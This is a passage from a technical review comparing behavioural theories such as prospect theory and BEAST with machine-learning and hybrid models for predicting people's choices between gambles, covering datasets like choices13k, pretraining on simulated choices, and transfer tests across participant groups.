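| Prospect theory with classic functions | Neural prospect theory | No later than about 1,800–2,000 problems |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Prospect theory | Above the size of earlier experiments, which had fewer than 300 problems |
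| BEAST | Context-dependent network | Not stated |

The first two bounds come from statements that a quarter and a fifth of the data were enough to learn functions that beat every classic proposal. The learned functions still resembled the classic ones. Utility rose more and more slowly as payoffs grew, and it differed between gains and losses. The weighting function overweighted low and medium probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the wider range of problems.

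The reversal between the two versions of prospect theory involves a constraint that helps only when data are scarce. The original version weights each probability separately, so it can prefer a clearly worse gamble. For example, a gamble might pay ten slightly different amounts, all just under 10, with a probability of 0.1 each. Under the earlier weighting function with γ = 0.7, each probability gets a weight of 0.168, for a total of 1.68. If utility is proportional to payoff, the gamble is then worth nearly 17, much more than a guaranteed 10. Cumulative prospect theory rules out such preferences because it weights ranked outcomes.

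Cumulative prospect theory predicted choices better than the original prospect theory when there were as few problems as in earlier experiments, but slightly worse when there were thousands. The 2026 errors, 0.0215 for the cumulative version and 0.0206 for the original, are consistent with this. Peterson and colleagues argue that the cumulative version became popular because it predicted better on small datasets. That can be only part of the reason, since Tversky and Kahneman introduced it to solve a theoretical problem with the original.

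The 2019 learning curve gives a closer estimate for a well-tuned network, which matched prospect theory at roughly 400 problems. With 416 problems, the network's error was 0.020, about the same as that of neural prospect theory with all the data. The estimate is rough because the 2019 curve also covers problems with hidden probabilities, to which prospect theory does not apply.

An unconstrained network needed fewer problems to catch up with prospect theory than neural prospect theory may have needed to beat the classic formulas. The crossover formula explains how this can happen. A network has a lot to learn, but it removes most of the theory's bias. Better utility and weighting functions remove only a little of that bias, so even a small disadvantage in variance can take thousands of problems to overcome.

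The evidence for BEAST is more indirect. Bourgin and colleagues report an error of 0.016 for the network trained first to imitate BEAST and then on 104 real problems. BEAST is unlikely to have predicted much better than that. Given the estimated noise floor, the network that started from random weights would reach 0.016 at about 700 problems, so BEAST's lead over it probably ended between 100 and 700 problems. The context-dependent network of 2021 may have needed more problems to overtake BEAST, since its final error appears to have been higher.

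So even the 210 problems in CPC18 were too few for an unaided network to beat prospect theory, and probably too few to beat BEAST. The number of problems needed also depends on the choice rates the network learns from. If more than 16 people had been observed per problem, the network might have overtaken the theories with fewer problems.

### A mixture of classic theories

The context-dependent network predicts well but explains little, so Peterson and colleagues used it to find where classic theory goes wrong. The largest discrepancies occurred in problems where every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and in problems where people chose between a likely loss and a highly uncertain gamble. The researchers took this as a hint that people use different strategies for different problems.

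Their new model, the mixture of theories, has two utility functions and two weighting functions:

V(A) = Σ [m u₁(xᵢ) + (1 − m) u₂(xᵢ)] × [k π₁(pᵢ) + (1 − k) π₂(pᵢ)]

The mixing weights m and k lie between 0 and 1. Two neural networks compute them from both gambles, so the value of one gamble can depend on the other. If every outcome of one gamble is better, the model skips this calculation and predicts a fixed choice rate learned from the data.

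In an invented example, a gamble offers an even chance of winning or losing 50. The function u₁ treats gains and losses alike, while u₂ counts losses double. With undistorted probabilities, the gamble is worth 0 under u₁ and −25 under u₂. If the network sets m to 1 when the gamble is paired with one alternative and to 0.5 when it is paired with another, the gamble is worth 0 in the first choice and −12.5 in the second.

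The trained components look much like the classic theories. One utility function was symmetric and the other was loss-averse. One weighting function left probabilities unchanged and the other gave too much weight to small ones. The highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility function the model used.

The mixture of theories had a slightly lower MSE than the context-dependent network and needed fewer training problems to predict well. In the 2026 repetition, its error was lower by a wider margin (0.0114 compared with 0.0134). In the original comparison, it predicted the majority's choice in 84.15% of problems, compared with 84.81% for the network.

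A model with even simpler components can come close. *A Random Rule Model* combines 12 fixed rules, such as choosing the gamble with the higher minimum payoff. Each rule selects one gamble or neither. The model predicts a choice rate from the weights of the rules that favour each gamble, and those weights depend on 12 summary statistics of the problem. The model has 143 adjustable parameters, all of which are used to set the weights.

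This model had an error of 0.0117 with all the training data. It beat the mixture of theories until the training set reached about 70% of its full size, or roughly 6,200 problems. So crossovers also occur between two models built from psychological ideas, and the model that has more to learn again needs more data. When rules were removed one at a time, accuracy fell most without the rules based on the most striking payoff comparisons or on regret. These rules compare the two gambles, which fits the 2021 finding about context.

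Two rules, one that always chooses the left gamble and one that always chooses the right, receive 54% of the weight. They may represent inattentive participants, or they may just absorb errors that the other ten rules can't explain.

Better predictions of choice rates carried over only partly to individuals. Peterson and colleagues adjusted the trained mixture of theories to each person's choices and tested it on that person's other decisions. Its average MSE was 0.058, 8% lower than the 0.063 of the best conventional form of prospect theory. By comparison, the mixture's error on choice rates was about 45% below that of neural prospect theory in the repetition. Each person answered only about 20 problems, which is little data for learning individual habits, and some of a person's choices would be unpredictable in any case.

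### Short formulas found by symbolic regression

Hong and colleagues used choices13k to test a form of symbolic regression. In symbolic regression, an algorithm combines variables, constants and operations into candidate formulas and keeps those that fit well for their length. Their version evolves a population of formulas through random changes and recombination, and a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, suggests improvements and new forms. They measured a formula's complexity by its number of elements.

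| Formula found | Complexity | MSE | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 2 | 0.0488 | 50.4% |
| Difference in expected value | 10 | 0.0256 | 77.2% |
| Expected utility | 14 | 0.0221 | 81.3% |
| Prospect theory | 30 | 0.0200 | 82.4% |
| Separate weighting of each gamble's advantage | 38 | 0.0190 | 81.1% |

The prospect theory formula values a gamble as

V = c₁ Σ exp[−c₂ (−ln pᵢ)^c₃] × sign(xᵢ)|xᵢ|^c₄

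The exponential part is a weighting function that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998. The formula is 82.4% accurate, compared with 82.33% for neural prospect theory. That difference is meaningless, because with 1,000 test problems such percentages have a standard error of about one point from sampling alone. But the result shows that a formula with eight constants can predict choices about as well as neural networks that learn both functions freely.

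The formula has eight constants because each gamble has its own four. It can therefore value the same gamble differently depending on whether it is option A or option B, which prospect theory does not allow. In the CPC15 space, only option B can have more than two outcomes, so the extra constants may partly capture how people react to complicated gambles. The search also used the data to choose the formula itself, so the number of constants understates how much the method learned from the data.

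These results show how much harder choices13k is for prospect theory than the 50 Zurich lotteries, on which it was 95% complete. In choices13k, the expected-value formula has an error of 0.0256 and prospect theory 0.0200, while gradient boosting has reached 0.0096. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore at most

(0.0256 − 0.0200) / (0.0256 − 0.0096) = 35%

A better model than gradient boosting would lower that figure further. The two studies asked people for different kinds of answers, but the drop from 95% to 35% is too large to attribute confidently to that difference. Errors caused by comparing gambles or by many outcomes cannot appear when people price two-outcome lotteries one at a time.

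### Whether machine learning overtook theory

Peterson and colleagues found that an unconstrained network beat every theory they tested that existed before choices13k, including BEAST and prospect theory. Some of its lead may come from learning the habits of online participants, whereas BEAST's developers built their model on students' choices in a laboratory.

But the most accurate model in the 2021 study was a hybrid, the mixture of theories. Neural networks determine how its functions are mixed, while the rule for combining payoffs and probabilities comes from prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues point out that this theoretical structure lets the model learn from fewer problems. It still took thousands of problems to train, so its success depended on both theory and machine learning.

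Peterson and colleagues suggest that limited data may have kept psychological theories simple. A theorist with 60 problems had no good way to estimate two utility functions and a rule for switching between them, and a model that included them would probably have predicted choices less accurately than a simpler one. On this view, large datasets make more complicated theories worth proposing. The 12-rule model supports this to some extent, because a psychologist could have written down its rules decades ago, but estimating when people follow each rule takes a large dataset.

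Existing theory was also still somewhat useful on large datasets. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested BEAST-GB, the gradient boosting model that had won CPC18 with inputs from BEAST. On two large datasets, it predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data.

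## Hybrid models: how much data theory saves

BEAST-GB and a neural network tested by Bourgin and colleagues use the theory BEAST differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. BEAST-GB outperforms neural networks on large datasets, but Bourgin and colleagues found that a network that had first learned to imitate BEAST ended up almost exactly as accurate as one that had not. Researchers can train a network on choices simulated from a theory before training it on human choices, give a learning algorithm the theory's predictions as extra inputs, or write the theory as a smooth formula and let an algorithm adjust its parts.

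### Pretraining on simulated choices

Bourgin and colleagues generated new choice problems, about 100,000 from the CPC15 space and 85,000 from the CPC18 space. They ran BEAST on every problem and trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predicted choice rates from the raw payoffs and probabilities. Then they continued training the network on human choice rates, a stage called fine-tuning. They call the weights that the network learns from BEAST a cognitive model prior.

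The simulated choices require no participants, and they teach the network roughly how payoffs and probabilities combine, which it could not learn from 90 real problems. Fine-tuning on human data then only has to correct BEAST's mistakes. Fine-tuning could also wipe out what the network learned from BEAST, so the researchers kept each adjustment very small by using a learning rate a thousandth of their usual one.

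Pretraining lowers v, the term in the crossover formula for how much the network has to learn from human data, without raising the network's bias. The network can still represent the same functions, so enough human data can move its predictions as far from BEAST's as necessary.

The table gives the test errors, multiplied by 100, that Bourgin and colleagues list for the two competition datasets. Their figure of 0.68 for the random forest on CPC18 is slightly higher than the organisers' 0.663.

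| Model | CPC15 | CPC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Published version of BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Random forest with BEAST's prediction as an input | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 0.48 |

On CPC15, the pretrained network had 24% less error than the best earlier model. For CPC18, the article gives the improvement over BEAST as "0.0022 (16%)", but the two figures come from different comparisons. The network's error was 0.0022 (31%) lower than BEAST's 0.0070, and 16% lower than the winner's 0.0057. The network's errors correspond to an ENO of about 26 on CPC15 and 29 on CPC18, based on the variances implied by the competitions' published scores.

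The lead of 0.09 on the table's scale over the CPC18 winner could be luck, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the competition's top two entries extended about 0.155 in each direction. The researchers also already had the test results, and they chose the network's design from about 20,000 combinations of settings.

These scores also don't show how much of the accuracy came from BEAST. The neural network trained without any theory, which had an error of 7.39 on CPC15, was small and used default settings, so it differed from the pretrained network in more than its starting weights.

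### The same network with and without BEAST

Bourgin and colleagues did make the like-for-like comparison on choices13k. They trained the same sparse network on the same shares of the data, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained to imitate BEAST. The last column below gives an estimate of how many problems the network that started from random weights would need to match the pretrained one, based on the learning curve and the noise floor of 0.0084 from the previous section.

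| Training problems | Reduction in MSE from pretraining | Problems needed without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 104 (1%) | 0.023 | about 700 |
| 416 (4%) | 0.0062 | about 1,200 |
| 2,601 (25%) | 0.0009 | about 4,200 |
| 5,203 (50%) | 0.0003 | about 6,700 |
| 7,804 (75%) | 0.0002 | about 9,700 |
| 10,405 (100%) | 0.00002 | about 10,700 |

With 104 problems, pretraining cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016, as much as a sevenfold increase in data would have. With 2,601 problems, it was worth a 60% increase in data. In absolute terms, it was worth between roughly 600 and 2,000 extra problems for training sets of up to three-quarters of the data, although the figures in the lower rows are rough because the article gives those error reductions to a single digit. BEAST thus worked like a fixed number of extra problems, which matters less as real ones accumulate.

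With all the data, pretraining reduced the network's error by about 2%, after subtracting the noise floor. The pretrained network still learned faster, needing fewer passes through the data. Bourgin and colleagues had not expected this speedup and found it useful when searching for good settings.

The value of this saving depends on the cost of human data. At the rates paid for choices13k, another 1,000 problems with 16 people each would require 800 participants and $600 in pay, before bonuses. For simple gambles online, theory therefore replaces data that is cheap to collect. The same saving would matter far more in a laboratory or with people who are hard to recruit.

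The researchers drew the choices13k problems from the same pool of simulated problems they used for pretraining, so pretraining may have included BEAST's predictions for some of the test problems. This is a fair use of the theory, because pretraining included no human choices on those problems and anyone can run BEAST on a new problem. But the network probably matched BEAST's predictions especially closely on those problems.

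Bourgin and colleagues did not establish whether a simpler theory, such as expected utility or prospect theory, would have saved as much data. Their experiment also could not show whether a theory has lasting value in another kind of hybrid. Pretraining changes only the network's starting point, so networks with and without pretraining will tend to make similar predictions once they have enough human data.

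### BEAST's predictions as inputs

When a theory's prediction is an input, the algorithm can use it on every new problem, however much data it was trained on. BEAST-GB, the gradient boosting model that won CPC18, has 38 inputs, including BEAST's prediction, the separate behavioural insights and the raw description of the problem. A researcher therefore has to run BEAST on every training problem and every new problem.

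Suppose BEAST predicts that people will take the gamble 20% of the time in a group of problems, but they actually take it 26% of the time when it has many outcomes and 18% otherwise. A tree can learn both corrections with one split on BEAST's prediction and another on the number of outcomes. Without the prediction, it would first have to learn from the payoffs and probabilities which problems belong in the group.

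A hybrid can predict worse than the theory behind it. In CPC15, Noti and colleagues entered a learned model with behavioural features and adjustments. It reproduced all 14 anomalies and beat every learning-based entry that lacked behavioural theory, but it finished 14th of 25, below BEAST itself.

Plonsky and colleagues (2025) report that BEAST-GB outperformed dozens of behavioural models, as well as neural networks trained on extensive data. They argue that a theory can be a useful anchor even when data are plentiful or the theory predicts poorly by itself.

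BEAST predicts poorly in some settings, such as the gains-only problems in Agassi and Plonsky's test with familiar decision makers. A hybrid can still benefit from BEAST there because the trees can learn to correct systematic errors. For instance, if BEAST's predictions are consistently too high for one kind of gamble, the algorithm can lower them for that kind only.

BEAST-GB also predicted choices in experimental contexts absent from its training data. According to Plonsky and colleagues, it did so better than "direct empirical generalization", which uses the behaviour observed in one context, without a model, as the prediction for another.

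A model can predict people's choices better than other people's actual choices do, and one likely reason is sampling error in the observed choices. In CPC18, BEAST-GB had an ENO of about 24, so it predicted the next person's choice better than the average of 16 people in the same experiment would have. Behaviour carried over from another experiment has that sampling error and may also reflect habits specific to the original setting.

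BEAST-GB's advantage over neural networks is weaker evidence that BEAST itself is still useful with large datasets, because the models also use different algorithms. On choices13k, boosted trees with simple statistics as inputs beat the context-dependent network by a wide margin without using BEAST.

Measuring the theory's contribution requires training the same boosted trees with and without it. Plonsky and colleagues did this on CPC18 and found that the trees predicted worse without BEAST's prediction. But one would expect a good theory to help when there are only 210 training problems.

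### Theories with learnable parts

A third kind of hybrid keeps a theory's equations and learns some of what goes into them. The neural version of expected utility that Peterson and colleagues tested on choices13k works this way, and so does their mixture of theories.

This method needs a differentiable theory, meaning one for which we can calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would change the prediction. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, then adjusts all the parameters to lower the error.

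Gradient descent cannot fit the original BEAST, because the model predicts by simulating people who draw payoffs at random and then choose. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves every simulated choice the same and occasionally flips one, so the predictions change in jumps, with no slope between jumps.

Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky (2023), in *BEAST-Net*, rewrote BEAST as a differentiable function whose parameters come from a neural network. A simplified version of BEAST shows how this can work, although its equations are not those of BEAST-Net. Take the earlier choice between a sure 30 shekels and an even chance of winning 50 or losing 1, and assume that each person runs only one mental simulation. Let the random error have a standard deviation of 7. One can then calculate the chance of gambling under each sampling tool directly, without simulating anyone:

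P(gamble) = 0.49 w_unbiased + 0.49 w_uniform + 0 × w_pessimistic + 0.11 w_sign

Each w is the probability that a person uses the corresponding tool. The coefficient for the unbiased tool is 0.49 because the tool draws the winning outcome half the time, and a person who draws the winning outcome nearly always gambles.

If people use the unbiased tool 43% of the time and each of the others 19% of the time, the predicted choice rate is about 0.32, but the observed rate was 0.23. Moving ten percentage points of use from the unbiased tool to the pessimistic one would lower the prediction by 0.049, so gradient descent shifts the weights that way. It makes the same calculation for thousands of problems at once. The fitted weights still have a psychological meaning because each is the probability of using a particular tool.

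Shoshan and colleagues report that BEAST-Net predicted better than the original BEAST and several other baselines on the largest public dataset of human choice tasks. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, 2024) describes a similar model, AS-BEAST, which also predicted better than BEAST and was about as accurate as deep neural networks.

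The improvement over BEAST suggests that BEAST loses accuracy on large datasets partly because its developers fixed some details in advance, such as the equal use of the three biased tools. The tie with deep networks suggests that the theory's basic structure reduces accuracy only slightly when data are plentiful, but it is not evidence that the structure improves accuracy.

Researchers also use this design for other kinds of behaviour. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) puts neural networks inside an interpretable model of how people learn from rewards. It estimates a very general form of each component of the model, then tests whether that component is necessary.

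### Distilling Bayesian models and tuning them on behaviour

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) applied pretraining to a different family of theories, Bayesian models of learning. These models assume that people start with a set of hypotheses, consider some more plausible than others, and update those beliefs as they see examples. The researchers tested their method on four tasks in which people learn concepts or rules from examples. None of the tasks involves gambles, but for each one they compared hybrid and theory-free versions of the same network.

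In one task, the number game, a hidden computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100, and people judge which other numbers it is likely to produce. Suppose it has produced 66 and 78, which are both even and both multiples of 6. The range has 50 even numbers but only 16 multiples of 6, so a program that picks at random from the multiples of 6 is (50/16)², or about ten, times as likely to produce that pair as one that picks from the even numbers. The Bayesian model therefore gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "evens" only 0.05.

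To transfer such a model into a network, Lake and colleagues repeatedly drew a hypothesis according to its prior plausibility, generated some examples from it, and trained the network to answer a question about a new item. This stage, which they call distillation, avoids the hardest part of Bayesian modelling, which is adding up the predictions of all the hypotheses that could explain the examples. After 100,000 of these exercises, the network's answers in the number game correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's.

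The researchers then fine-tuned the network on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers. They used 26 other sets to decide when to stop, so the data determined how far the network moved away from the theory. After tuning, its predictions for 66 and 78 corresponded to a weight of 0.46 on "evens". People apparently gave the simpler rule much more weight than the Bayesian model assumes.

They also trained one network that skipped the fine-tuning and another that skipped the distillation. All three had the same architecture, with about 30 million weights. The table gives the log-likelihood of people's held-out responses, which is the sum of the log probabilities a model assigned to those responses. Values closer to zero are better.

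| Task | Bayesian model | Distillation only | Human data only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| Learning logical rules about sets of objects | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Sorting objects by shape, colour and size | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Following instructions in a made-up language | – | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

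The network trained in both stages predicted best in every task, and the one trained only on human data predicted worst. For the made-up language, the human data came from 166 people, which is far too little data to train 30 million weights from scratch.

In the number game, however, the models' ranking depends on the measure. The network trained only on human data had a typical error of 22 percentage points in predicting the share of people who said yes, compared with 30 for the Bayesian model and 15 for the hybrid. By that measure, 178 sets of numbers were enough for the network to beat the Bayesian model, though its predictions correlated less strongly with people's answers than the Bayesian model's did.

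The number game's Bayesian model is simple enough to fit by gradient descent, which also allows a comparison between pretraining a network and learning the parts of a theory. Learning a separate prior probability for each of the 5,084 hypotheses did not improve the model's log-likelihood. When Lake and colleagues also let the model learn how likely each number is under each hypothesis, the log-likelihood rose to −28,737, a gain about four-fifths as large as the hybrid network's. But that version has more than half a million parameters and keeps little of the original theory beyond its starting point.

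The most accurate theory may not be the best one to distil. The best earlier Bayesian model of the logical rules treated about half of the object labels as random noise. Lake and colleagues removed the noise before distillation and let the network learn people's irregularities from the human data. In their informal experiments, theories with broader priors and less randomness tended to produce better hybrids. If that holds for gambles, researchers might get a better hybrid by pretraining a network on a version of BEAST with less random error, even if that version predicts people's choices less accurately on its own.

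### Saving data or adding accuracy

These results are consistent with two interpretations. The first is that a theory only saves data, because a flexible model eventually learns everything useful in the theory. The second is that a theory makes predictions more accurate even with thousands of training problems. Lake and colleagues lean towards the first, since they expect that researchers with very large behavioural datasets can skip distillation. Plonsky and colleagues defend the second.

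| Comparison | Same algorithm with and without theory? | Human training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with and without BEAST pretraining | Yes | 104 to 10,405 problems | A large lead shrinks to almost nothing |
| Boosted trees with and without BEAST's prediction | Yes | 210 problems | The theory helps |
| Network with and without distillation | Yes | One amount per task | The theory helps |
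| BEAST-GB and neural networks | No | Two large datasets | BEAST-GB predicts better |
| AS-BEAST and deep networks | No | Largest public dataset | Similar accuracy |

Only the first comparison uses the same algorithm across a wide range of dataset sizes, and it favours the first reading. But models that use the same algorithm may not be equally well tuned. Bourgin and colleagues used one network design for all their tasks, including imitating BEAST. In the CPC18 test, the trees kept the settings chosen for the full set of inputs. Lake and colleagues gave their theory-free network the same 30 million weights as the hybrid, although a smaller network might have performed better with so little data.

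All three choices could make theory look more useful than it is, especially on small datasets. That makes the near-tie at 10,405 problems more convincing, because the network without BEAST caught up despite any disadvantage these choices gave it.

Comparisons between different algorithms are harder to interpret because theory-free networks vary in quality. Their reported errors on choices13k range from 0.0091 to 0.0134, though not all were measured on the same selection of problems. A hybrid could easily beat one of these networks and lose to another.

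There is also little accuracy left to gain on this dataset. The noise floor is about 0.0084, so a perfect model would improve on the best network by only about 0.0007. A lasting benefit from theory would be easier to detect in a dataset with more people per problem.

BEAST-GB's success in unseen contexts fits either reading. A researcher may have data on 10,000 problems from one experiment but none from the setting where choices need to be predicted. A theory can then help for the same reason it helps with 104 problems, which is that relevant data are scarce.

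Lake and colleagues found something similar in the object-sorting task. They fine-tuned a distilled network on one study and tested it on people from another study, run six years later with different instructions. Its log-likelihood was −5,331, close to the −5,299 of a network fine-tuned on the later study. The network trained only on human data scored −5,927.

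## Tests on other datasets and other participants

A network that predicts unseen choices13k problems well may have learned how people in general choose between gambles, habits peculiar to the online workers who produced the data, or both. Splitting one dataset at random cannot show which, because the same kind of participant answers the training and test problems. Researchers therefore use transfer tests, in which they train a model on one dataset and score it on another from a separate experiment.

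### Between laboratory students and online workers

Thomas and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets, CPC15 and choices13k, and tested them on the other. The CPC15 participants were students in Israeli laboratories, while the choices13k participants worked online in the United States. Thomas and colleagues rebuilt Bourgin and colleagues' network and pretrained it to imitate BEAST. They then fine-tuned one copy on the 90 CPC15 training problems and another on 80% of choices13k. They also trained random forests on each dataset, with psychological features among the inputs.

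The table gives errors on the test problems, multiplied by 100. For CPC18, the researchers kept only the problems in CPC15's format, about 72% of the test set.

| Model | Human training data | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | CPC15 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Pretrained network | CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Random forest | choices13k | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
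| Pretrained network | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Network without pretraining | choices13k | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |

The network tuned on CPC15 had the lowest error on both laboratory datasets and the highest on choices13k. The CPC18 test problems were also new to it, and different students answered them, yet its error rose only from 0.53 to 0.64. It had therefore learned something that predicted the choices of other students at the same universities much better than those of online workers.

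The network tuned on choices13k did not transfer well either. Its error rose from 1.00 on choices13k to 1.38 on CPC15, which understates the change because CPC15 has a much lower noise floor. Subtracting the floors estimated earlier, about 0.84 for choices13k and 0.13 for CPC15, leaves an error of about 0.2 on choices13k and 1.25 on CPC15.

On the laboratory problems, this network was no better than a random forest trained on the same online data. It was slightly more accurate on the 60 CPC15 test problems and less accurate on the other 90, which neither model had used for training. Over all 150, the forest's error was 1.63 and the network's was 1.70. A forest trained on 90 laboratory problems had an error of 1.10 on the CPC15 test set, so 90 problems answered by students were better training data for predicting students' choices than 10,000 answered online.

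Even so, much of what the network learned from the online data carried over. Always predicting one half gives an error of 7.62 on the CPC15 test problems, and the network removed about 83% of the error above the noise floor. It also predicted better than any of the three prospect theory entries in CPC15. According to Agassi and Plonsky, the best of them had 187% of BEAST's error, or about 1.8. The network did not beat BEAST, but BEAST's developers had built it on CPC15 data.

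Pretraining on BEAST lowered the network's error by 0.30 on choices13k, and by more on the other datasets, 0.56 on CPC15 and 0.82 on CPC18. The larger gains may show an advantage of theory, but BEAST's parameters were estimated from the choices of laboratory students, so pretraining also gave the network indirect information about them. The rebuilt network without pretraining was also weaker than the original, which had reached an error of about 0.95 on choices13k, so better training might have reduced the benefit of pretraining.

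### Online choices closer to an even split

CPC15 and choices13k have few problems in common, so Thomas and colleagues could not compare the two groups' choices directly. Instead they used two networks, one trained on each dataset, to predict the choice rates for the choices13k problems, and looked for features of the problems that explained the differences between the predictions. The raw payoffs and probabilities explained 12% of the variance in these differences. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding psychological features raised it to 58%. The networks disagreed most when one option was clearly better, because the network trained on choices13k predicted rates closer to one half.

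The pattern is easiest to see when one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff, and a better chance for some. Consider these two gambles:

| | Chance of at least $12 | At least $14 | At least $90 | At least $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $12 (5%), $14 (5%) or $96 (90%) | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| B: $12 (10%), $90 (5%) or $96 (85%) | 100% | 90% | 90% | 85% |

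Gamble A dominates, so anyone who prefers more money to less should take it. In 95% of such problems in CPC15, participants chose the dominating gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%. Sampling error explains part of the wider range, because far fewer people answered each online problem, but it would not move the rates towards 50%.

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online choices contained more noise. They modelled this by assuming that a share g of online participants guess, while the rest choose as the students did but less consistently. If the laboratory network predicts a rate p, the predicted online rate is

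0.5g + (1 − g) × σ(f × ln[p/(1 − p)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log odds back into a probability, and a value of f below 1 moves the non-guessers' choices towards an even split. Fitting the two parameters to choices13k gave g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. A gamble that 95% of students would take then has a predicted online rate of 76%, and a gamble that 35% would take has a predicted rate of 43%.

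This adjustment lowered the laboratory network's error on the choices13k test problems from 2.77 to 1.53, closing 70% of the gap to the pretrained network trained on choices13k. On CPC15, the same adjustment raised its error from 0.53 to 1.43. Two numbers can thus describe most of the difference between the datasets. However, the researchers estimated those numbers from choices13k, so the adjusted network no longer predicts online behaviour from laboratory data alone.

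The formula does not show that 28% of the participants were guessing, because online participants also played for less money and had less practice with each problem, and either difference could push choices towards an even split. The laboratory may not be the right standard either. Thomas and colleagues cite one study in which Mechanical Turk workers did better on an attention check than laboratory participants, but also a meta-analysis that was very critical of data from the platform.

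Noise also affects what researchers can conclude from the models trained on choices13k. In 16% of the problems, one gamble dominates the other, and the mixture of theories learns a fixed rate at which people choose the better one. A rate learned from online participants would be too low for the students in CPC15. The context-dependent network also differed most from classic theory on these problems, and some of its lead there may come from learning how often online participants make mistakes.

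The crossover point with BEAST also depends on whether the theory is adjusted for noisier participants. With its laboratory parameters, BEAST had an error of 2.53 on choices13k. On the learning curve of Bourgin and colleagues, a network without any theory needs about 240 problems to match that error, and about 850 to match the noise-adjusted laboratory network's 1.53. The laboratory network is a hybrid, so the second figure does not apply to BEAST alone, but it suggests that a theory adjusted for noisier participants would keep its lead for longer.

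Peterson and colleagues got similar results with 1,000 new problems, and Thomas and colleagues note that the participants in that replication came from Prolific, a different online platform. The ranking of the models therefore did not depend on one group of workers. But if people on both platforms answer with similar noise, a model that has learned the noise will pass this test as easily as one that has learned people's preferences. The replication does not show how the models would rank with participants in a laboratory.

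### Transfer across 44 groups of participants

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared theories and learned models across many more groups. It used 44 samples from 14 papers, including 30 from a single study of 30 countries. Participants had stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a two-outcome lottery, so the models predicted these amounts instead of choice rates.

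The theories were expected utility, with one parameter, and cumulative prospect theory, with up to four. The learned models were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries in the training data.

When the researchers trained and tested the models within the same group, both learned models predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's average error was only 6% higher than the forest's, while expected utility's was 21% higher. The test also favoured the learned models, because it randomly divided the answers, rather than the lotteries, between training and testing.

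The models' ranking reversed when Andrews and colleagues trained them on one group and tested them on another. They divided each model's error by the lowest error any of the models could achieve when fitted to the target group itself. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest sometimes transferred as well as the theory, but its ratios were much higher in the worst cases.

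The 30-country study gives evidence against the idea that flexible models transfer badly because they learn the quirks of the people they were trained on. Participants in 29 of the countries priced the same 27 lotteries, and those in the remaining country priced 23 of them. When the researchers transferred models only among these countries, the ranges of error for theories and learned models were almost indistinguishable. Differences between participants from different countries hurt both kinds of model about equally.

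The learned models did badly when the lotteries changed. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sees only one training example, in which people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree fits that example perfectly by predicting $3 for every lottery. Expected utility also fits it, with u(x) = x^0.58. (The article prints a parameter that implies an exponent of 0.36, which would value the lottery at about $1.46.)

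Suppose people value a new lottery, with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, at $11. Expected utility predicts $10.87, while the tree still predicts $3. If a new group had instead valued the original lottery at $4, both models would have been wrong by $1.

The researchers then tried to predict the ratio of the forest's transfer error to prospect theory's, using only information about the lotteries and the sample sizes. Their predictions had about 70% less squared error than a constant prediction. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. A decision tree with one split predicted that a forest trained on one of those groups would have 5.47 times prospect theory's transfer error, and that a forest trained on any other group would have 1.43 times.

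These results leave open whether a model trained on thousands of varied problems would transfer worse than a theory. The samples contain 2,753 answers on average, but in 30 of the 44 groups these answers concern at most 27 lotteries. Measured by the number of distinct problems, these datasets are small, and theories should predict better on small datasets. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap, as one would expect if the forest's training data had lacked variety.

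The choice of learned models also matters. A random forest cannot predict a value outside the range of the answers it was trained on, and the kernel regression's predictions fall towards zero for lotteries unlike any in the training data. Giving the forest each lottery's expected value as an input, or training it to predict the difference from expected value, might have avoided many of the worst errors. BEAST-GB, a hybrid model that predicted choices in new experimental contexts, already has this kind of structure.

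The two transfer studies suggest that training a model on thousands of varied problems can solve part of the difficulty by making new gambles resemble ones in its training data. But adding more problems answered by the same kind of participant gives the model no information about how another population behaves. In the crossover formula, a difference between populations adds to the learned model's bias b, which stays the same however large n becomes. If that bias exceeds the theory's bias in the new population, the learned model never overtakes the theory.

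### Nineteen datasets from published experiments

Another way to test models more widely is to pool existing experiments. *The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2021; in print 2022) compared 58 models on 19 datasets, with more than 1,800 problems, 825 people and 76,910 choices. All the gambles had known probabilities and at most two outcomes.
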